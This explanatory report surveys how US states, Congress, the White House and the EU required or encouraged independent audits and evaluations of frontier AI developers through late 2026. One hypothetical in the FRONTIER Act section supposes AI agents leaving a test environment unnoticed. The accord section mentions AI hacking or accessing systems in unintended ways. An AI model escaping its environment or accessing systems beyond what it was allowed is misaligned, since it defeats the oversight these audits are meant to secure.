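Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from published findings, and it soon used that right extensively. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The letter allows redactions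 to protect intellectual property, so this did not necessarily break its conditions. METR was also free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Still, readers could check little of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign, but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped this first phase would lead to fuller access.

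In September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. In November, Amodei asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legislation that would make auditing and embedded evaluators part of the rules for frontier AI, along with limits on how quickly AI could improve itself.

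## How did American states come to require and certify auditors?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Legislators in California and New York had drafted similar requirements, but these were vetoed by a governor or dropped in later negotiations. California instead passed two laws that set rules for auditors but don't require any company to hire them.

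### California loses its audit clause twice

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, developers of these models would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. This objection applied to the whole bill, so it was unclear whether he would accept audits in another form.

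Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice on frontier AI. Their final report, from June 2025, said that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" if commercial incentives are to serve the public. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which quotes the line, counts it as a recommendation for third-party audits. But risk assessment is broader than the audit in SB 1047. An assessor might ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company followed the rules. The experts also took no position on any particular bill, so legislators could cite the report in favour of outside checks but could not learn from it which kind to require.

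Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. One version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they were following their own safety protocols. The auditor could have seen any material reasonably necessary, and the results would have gone to the state's attorney general. The enacted law dropped the audit requirement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "self-described policy commitment" and not an audit mandate.

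As with SB 53, legislators took audit clauses out of bills on biased health software and on companion chatbots, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) recounts. The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations. They wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They argued that auditors would need credentials, common standards, a duty of confidentiality and penalties for misconduct before companies, courts or the public could rely on them. The committee concluded that legislators were interested in audits but had no framework for deciding who could carry them out.

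That reading of the letter is generous, because its signatories were opposing AB 1405, a bill to register auditors that would have provided part of what they said was missing. But they were right that the field lacked common standards, as Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour audits, had also acknowledged.

### New York drops its audit clause to match California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came closer. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written that month, lists an annual independent third-party audit among the Act's requirements for developers. They would have had to publish a redacted report and submit it to the state's homeland security division.

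Hochul had already agreed with legislators to change the law. In a memorandum accompanying her signature, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her solution was to align it with California's law. The amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's law did not require audits, so the amendment dropped New York's audit requirement "entirely", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also removed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

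Later accounts differ on whether New York's amended law still requires an audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, wrote that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply. That matches neither version, since the original required an audit every year and the amended law requires none. Latham & Watkins also list an audit as "not required" in New York. When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they will not have to hire an auditor.

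### What will Illinois auditors check?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes most of its text from the California and New York laws and adds the audit requirement that both states had dropped. A company must undergo audits if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These conditions would exempt a well-funded laboratory with a very capable model but few customers, as well as a rich company that builds products on someone else's model.

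The audit covers compliance with the part of the Act that sets out developers' main duties. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to add stronger filters if the score passes a set threshold. The auditor would check that the framework covers the ten subjects the Act lists, including the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. It would also check that the developer ran the tests and added the filters when the framework required them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the authority to do their jobs.

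The developer still chooses the threshold. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, have the evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward, but he also wanted outsiders to judge the risks themselves and whether a model was ready for release.

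The Act does give auditors one way to look beyond the framework. The same part of it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer states publicly that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance would have grounds to ask for the evidence. The Act does not tell auditors to run their own tests, so how far they go will depend on how they interpret their task.

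### Who can audit, and what the public will see

Under the Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But the Act does not require auditors to have a licence or state approval, or developers to change auditors after a few years. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells the developer other consulting services could be its auditor. Raji and colleagues had warned that auditors who want repeat business might be lenient, and the ban on result-based fees does little to prevent that.

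Auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, including the full text of anything the developer has published in redacted form. To protect its secrets, the developer may forbid them to copy documents or take notes, and may let them read the materials only on its premises. The access clause does not mention interviews with staff or use of the models, so auditors will have to negotiate for these or argue that they count as necessary materials.

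The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material failures, recommend improvements, describe the audit methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must give the type of and reason for each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what was redacted.

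The developer sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state emergency management agency. The Act lets the developer keep its redactions even if they ask to see the report. The attorney general will therefore usually start from the redacted copy when deciding whether to sue, though an investigation or lawsuit might produce the missing parts. The Act exempts any full copies the state holds from public records requests.

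A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. No official can stop a release because of a bad audit, although a report that the company ignored its framework would be useful evidence in court. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum first fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so a company could save money by skipping its first audit, though it would risk bad publicity and larger fines later.

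Large developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027 and publish a framework from 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

### Why did the audit clause survive in Illinois?

The bill passed quickly with support from both parties. Senators adopted four amendments on 21 May 2026 and passed it the same day by 52 votes to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House passed it six days later by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Eleven Republicans eventually signed on as sponsors, though all five votes against the bill came from Republican senators. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which combined audits of large frontier developers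 with rules for chatbots.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill as it went through the legislature, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York also had a role in setting a "de facto national direction". Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

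The companies' support for the bill is better evidence of agreement than most of what they said that summer, because the bill was specific and would bind them. They gave that support before they published their federal proposals in June and before anyone outside knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill would place a fairly small burden on them. The audit checks rules that the company has largely written for itself, it starts in 2028, and competitors of the same size have to pay for one too.

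TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, opposed the audit clause. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee on 20 May that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards, certifications or clear guardrails. Some of the audit is objective, such as checking whether a company published a report on time. But whether its internal controls are good enough is a matter of judgement, and two auditors could easily disagree. The late start leaves time for someone to write standards, but the Act does not give anyone that job. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

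Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Act lets a developer follow a federal law instead if the state has designated that law as equivalent. The state may do so only if the federal law requires audits that are at least as strict in substance.

### California creates auditors without requiring audits

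On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports him saying that "recent incidents" had reinforced the need for safeguards. Both bills dated from 2025, so those incidents did not prompt them, though they may have made the bills easier to sign.

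SB 813 contains no audit requirement, although Fox-Sowell refers to "California's new audit requirements". The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California.

The law directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set rules for recognising competent verifiers. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide what applicants have to submit, what criteria they must meet, and when it will suspend or remove verifiers. It must consider applicants' technical expertise and their ability to manage conflicts of interest. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. Once designated, it must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

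*California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by the California State Senate, describes the bill as requiring the state to certify IVOs by January 2028. The enacted text sets that deadline for the rules, not for certification, so the agency could meet it without having approved any organisation.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

SB 813 changed more than almost any other bill in this debate. It originally dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep client records. In its first AI version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. As legislators rewrote the bill, they reduced the legal benefit for certified companies.

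Suppose an AI tutor gives a student dangerous instructions for a chemistry experiment, and the injured student sues the developer.

- In the first version on AI, certification was an "affirmative defence". The developer could defeat the claim by proving that the tutor had a valid certificate at the time of the injury.
- The next version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, so the student would have had to prove otherwise.
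- Under the enacted law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court can take the audit into account, but the developer still has to defend its conduct.

The final version is much fairer to the student, who had no say in choosing the verifier. But Fathom, which sponsored the bill, had designed its model around offering legal protection to developers that volunteered. California kept verification voluntary but removed most of that protection. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or to have something to show a court, but both reasons depend on how much people come to trust IVOs.

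Legislators also changed who would run the scheme. As late as July 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write both the minimum and the advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Chamber preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called for standards written by outside experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology" when arguing for the bill in general. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, wrote that technical rules in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect.

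Instead of a commission, the enacted law requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to consider standards written by other bodies. This meets much of the Chamber's objection but less of TechNet's. TechNet had complained that California, Ohio and Connecticut were each developing their own version of the idea and that companies might face incompatible definitions of good practice. The law only requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable.

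### A register that auditors cannot avoid

AB 1405 is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer is following its SB 53 framework would probably need to register, but an evaluator that only tests what a model can do, as METR did for OpenAI in 2025, probably would not.

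Registered auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have a financial or business relationship with it that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence (a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count);
- check their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the company;
- look for a job with the company while they are auditing it;
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

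An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them start work there as soon as the audit ends, provided that they did not discuss the job during the audit. Auditors therefore still have some reason to avoid offending a possible employer.

Each report must describe the audit's limits, including any evidence the auditor could not get, which would help readers see when a company had withheld something. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants may instead follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence. If an accountant breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates.

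To register, auditors submit their contact details, qualifications, and a description of their services and procedures. They don't have to pass a test, and registration does not accredit them. The agency publishes most of what they submit, with a notice that the state does not endorse them. It can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general, so the scheme relies on finding bad auditors after they have started work.

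It may also be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law allows the agency to charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split even the lower figure equally, each would owe $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small nonprofit.

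### Which laws create a duty to be audited?

Two other states took smaller steps in 2026. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Connecticut's SB 5 sets up a voluntary pilot.

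| Measure | Must developers undergo an audit? | What it does about auditors | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Sets conditions on competence and financial independence, with no licence | January 2028 |
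| California SB 813 | No | Lets the state designate IVOs | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Makes compliance auditors register and follow rules on independence | January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | Studies a licensing scheme | Possible bill in early 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No | Runs a voluntary pilot | Authorised in 2026 |

Illinois's duty to hire auditors and California's rules for auditors would work better together, but neither state's law refers to the other's. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors a year before California's register becomes compulsory, and they may choose a firm that California has never registered or designated.

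## What have Congress and the White House done?

By early December 2026, no federal law required AI developers to undergo independent audits, though members of the House of Representatives had written two texts that would. The White House relied on promises instead. In June it asked developers to let the government test their models before release, and in September six companies promised President Trump they would hire outside auditors.

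### The Great American AI Act draft

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put their names to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June. Members circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. Most of the draft's sections dealt with subjects other than auditing, such as retraining workers and funding research.

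The part on frontier developers would make Fathom's idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs) compulsory. CAISI, the government's AI testing and standards centre, would license the IVOs. A developer would have to hire one if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The first review would be due within a year of enactment, with further reviews every six months. CAISI could demand extra reviews, for example after a serious incident.

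Like an Illinois auditor, an IVO would check compliance, but it would also judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough. Under the draft, a framework was good enough if its precautions made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, so two honest IVOs could examine the same company and disagree.

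An IVO could refer a violation to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who had signed up to receive its reports, but it could not itself fine or sue the developer. If the violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer it within seven days. The attorneys general could then sue for a court order or for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, though a federal lawsuit would pause a state's lawsuit over the same violations.

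The IVO itself would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had reviewed. An injured person would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. This would make it easier for small organisations to enter the field. But unlike the insurers that LawAI prefers, a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

The draft also included a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and the ban drew opposition. It would have applied to all AI models, not only the frontier models that IVOs would review. States could still have regulated models after deployment. It was unclear whether the ban would have covered Illinois's audit law, because a safety framework covers both a model's training and its release. The federal audit duty would also have expired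 after three years unless Congress renewed it.

### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. They had developed it as part of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

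The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sorts them into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
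| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The lower revenue threshold would cover some well-funded laboratories with few customers, which Illinois exempts. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

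The annual audit of large developers closely resembles the one in Illinois. The developer chooses and pays an auditor to check whether it has followed its own framework. The conditions on auditors' competence and financial independence are almost the same as in Illinois, and these auditors would not need a licence either.

The federal version is stronger in three ways. Auditors could have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents, whereas the Illinois access clause mentions only materials. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company would have less freedom to set itself easy standards. The maximum fine is $1 million per day of violation, so a month's delay in hiring an auditor could cost a company $30 million.

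The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The text is inconsistent about which version officials would see. One clause gives them the redacted version, while another requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

Very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate. This review would cover models that a company uses only internally. Like the June draft, the bill lets the developer choose its IVO, but only from those the government has licensed. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. The department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest.

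The bill moves licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. By November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That raised concerns about the centre's independence and made the question of who grants licences more pressing. But the new official would also be open to political pressure, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint them.

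The June draft set a fixed date for the first IVO reviews, but under the FRONTIER Act the duty starts a year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. This avoids ordering companies to hire organisations that do not exist, but the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. The sponsors evidently thought a shortage was possible, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

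### What could follow a bad report?

An IVO would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. By contrast, when METR tested OpenAI's model in 2025, OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy. Officials could challenge excessive redactions, and the department and the attorney general could read the full text.

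For example, an IVO might find that a company would not notice if its agents left a test environment, and recommend better monitoring. The company would have to respond, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendation. The IVO could record that the response was inadequate. The department's rules could make some corrections compulsory, but if they didn't cover this one, the company could carry on without making it.

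The government would have much more power in an emergency. If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

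Illinois gives its officials no such power. But the IVO would only warn of the danger, and a cabinet member would decide whether to act. The bill would also bar other officials, including the president, from restricting a model by any other means on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The FRONTIER Act adds an exception, missing from the June draft, that would let the IVO keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find.

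### The effect on state audit laws

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but the override would be permanent. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, incident reporting, and outside auditing or verification. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

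Illinois's audit requirement clearly falls within the third area. The state might argue that an obligation it had already enacted was not "new", a word the bill does not define. California's laws have a better chance of surviving because AB 1405 puts duties on auditors rather than developers, and SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier.

The bill's timing could also leave a gap in audit requirements. The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but large developers would not need a federal audit until a year later. If the bill became law in January 2027, federal audits would begin in January 2028, when Illinois's are also due to start. If it became law in July 2027, Illinois might be unable to enforce its audit requirement for the first half of 2028, before the federal one began.

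The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, asked for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no action after the referral.

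OpenAI supported the bill's audit provision later that month, but the provision has not become law. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Voluntary testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same date that appears on the House draft. The order asks AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also directs federal agencies to develop tests of how well models can hack and to set up a clearinghouse for information about security flaws.

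Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* points out that the order states the process is voluntary and creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement. An earlier version, which Trump postponed in May, allowed 90 days for the review. The cut to 30 days was a victory for the industry, according to a Politico report quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Thirty days would still be more than METR got to test OpenAI's o1-preview or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it is only an upper limit, and a company can offer less time or none.

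Trump's advisers disagreed about how far the order should go. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites anonymous sources in Politico who described three camps. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, favoured innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group that wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos into weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models, and the order largely follows their approach.

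Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the order did not give CAISI a role and that the Commerce Department declined to explain why. The omission was odd because the centre had been testing models before release since 2024.

Tests under the order are model evaluations, so they would not establish whether a company had followed its safety framework.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The government was facing growing scrutiny after the summer's hacking incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

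The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company would:

1. put "robust internal controls" in place, including measures to ensure that its AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. have an internal team monitor the safety of its models;
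3. work with an "independent external auditor";
4. set up a committee of its board to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no consequence beyond any embarrassment. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

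Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more positive and thought the accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Earlier that month, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to take in outside evaluators. The accord was probably more demanding for Meta, which had been largely absent from those discussions.

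Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to The Next Web. Both had joined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, and Microsoft's chief executive had praised the idea of embedded evaluators weeks earlier.

Accounts of the accord differ on the auditor's job. Rugaber and colleagues describe an auditor who assesses whether a company's internal controls work, while The Straits Times describes auditors who assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could do the first by examining records and interviewing staff, but the second requires testing the models. The accord left other practical questions open, including who would qualify as an auditor. The external auditor's report goes to the company's board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish it.

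Congress did not fill these gaps. On the day of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. That week, a Republican objection blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). When the Senate tries to pass a bill without a formal vote, one senator's objection can stop it, so the episode doesn't show how a majority would have voted on mandatory reviews.

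### Deadlines for hiring an auditor, but not for an audit

Trump had said that about ten people might oversee the accord. In October he announced a task force instead, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December the task force's leaders met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding".

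By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for board reviews is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

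Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that none of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish any work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards the auditor would check. Its board committee could also meet before the auditor has reported. Since each company writes its own standards, two auditors could give favorable reports to companies with very different controls.

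The White House did not name an auditor for any of the six companies when it announced the deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI had already chosen outside assessors in the autumn, both including METR, and OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. It is unclear whether those assessors count as external auditors, because December's statement describes an auditor's job only as monitoring "model safety". METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, for example, examined the pace of the company's research, not whether its internal controls work.

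## What do Europe, Britain and Singapore do about independent assessment?

The European Union, Britain and Singapore all encourage outside assessment of AI, but none requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois will from 2028. The EU has a voluntary code on outside testing and a regulator that can examine models itself. Britain and Singapore have focused on building an industry of testers and auditors for businesses that use AI.

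### What must developers do in Europe?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires these companies to test their models, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find, but it does not specify who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, refers to "internal or independent external testing", so a company could comply using only its own staff. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, but the EU did not extend that duty to AI developers.

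The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to convince the Commission in some other way. The independent experts who led drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

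Companies that sign the Code promise to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators may not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer may not control their conclusions. The Code does not explain when a fee amounts to financial dependence. Evaluators should get whatever access the test needs, which may include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, about twice as long as METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

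There are two exceptions. Under one, a company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of quick tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not know of any change that would materially increase the risk. This exception would suit a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product, but a model that sets new records would rarely qualify. The earlier model can be one that was on sale before the Code came out, even if no outsider ever tested it.

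The second exception applies when a company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company may release the model without outside testing, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European rule is more flexible than the American FRONTIER Act, which would delay the duty until a verifier was available. But the European rule also gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason not to search hard.

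After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not sue them or cut off their accounts for testing the model or publishing what they find, if they follow rules on privacy, safety and disclosure. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour researchers proposed in 2024, except that the company still selects the evaluators, using its published criteria.

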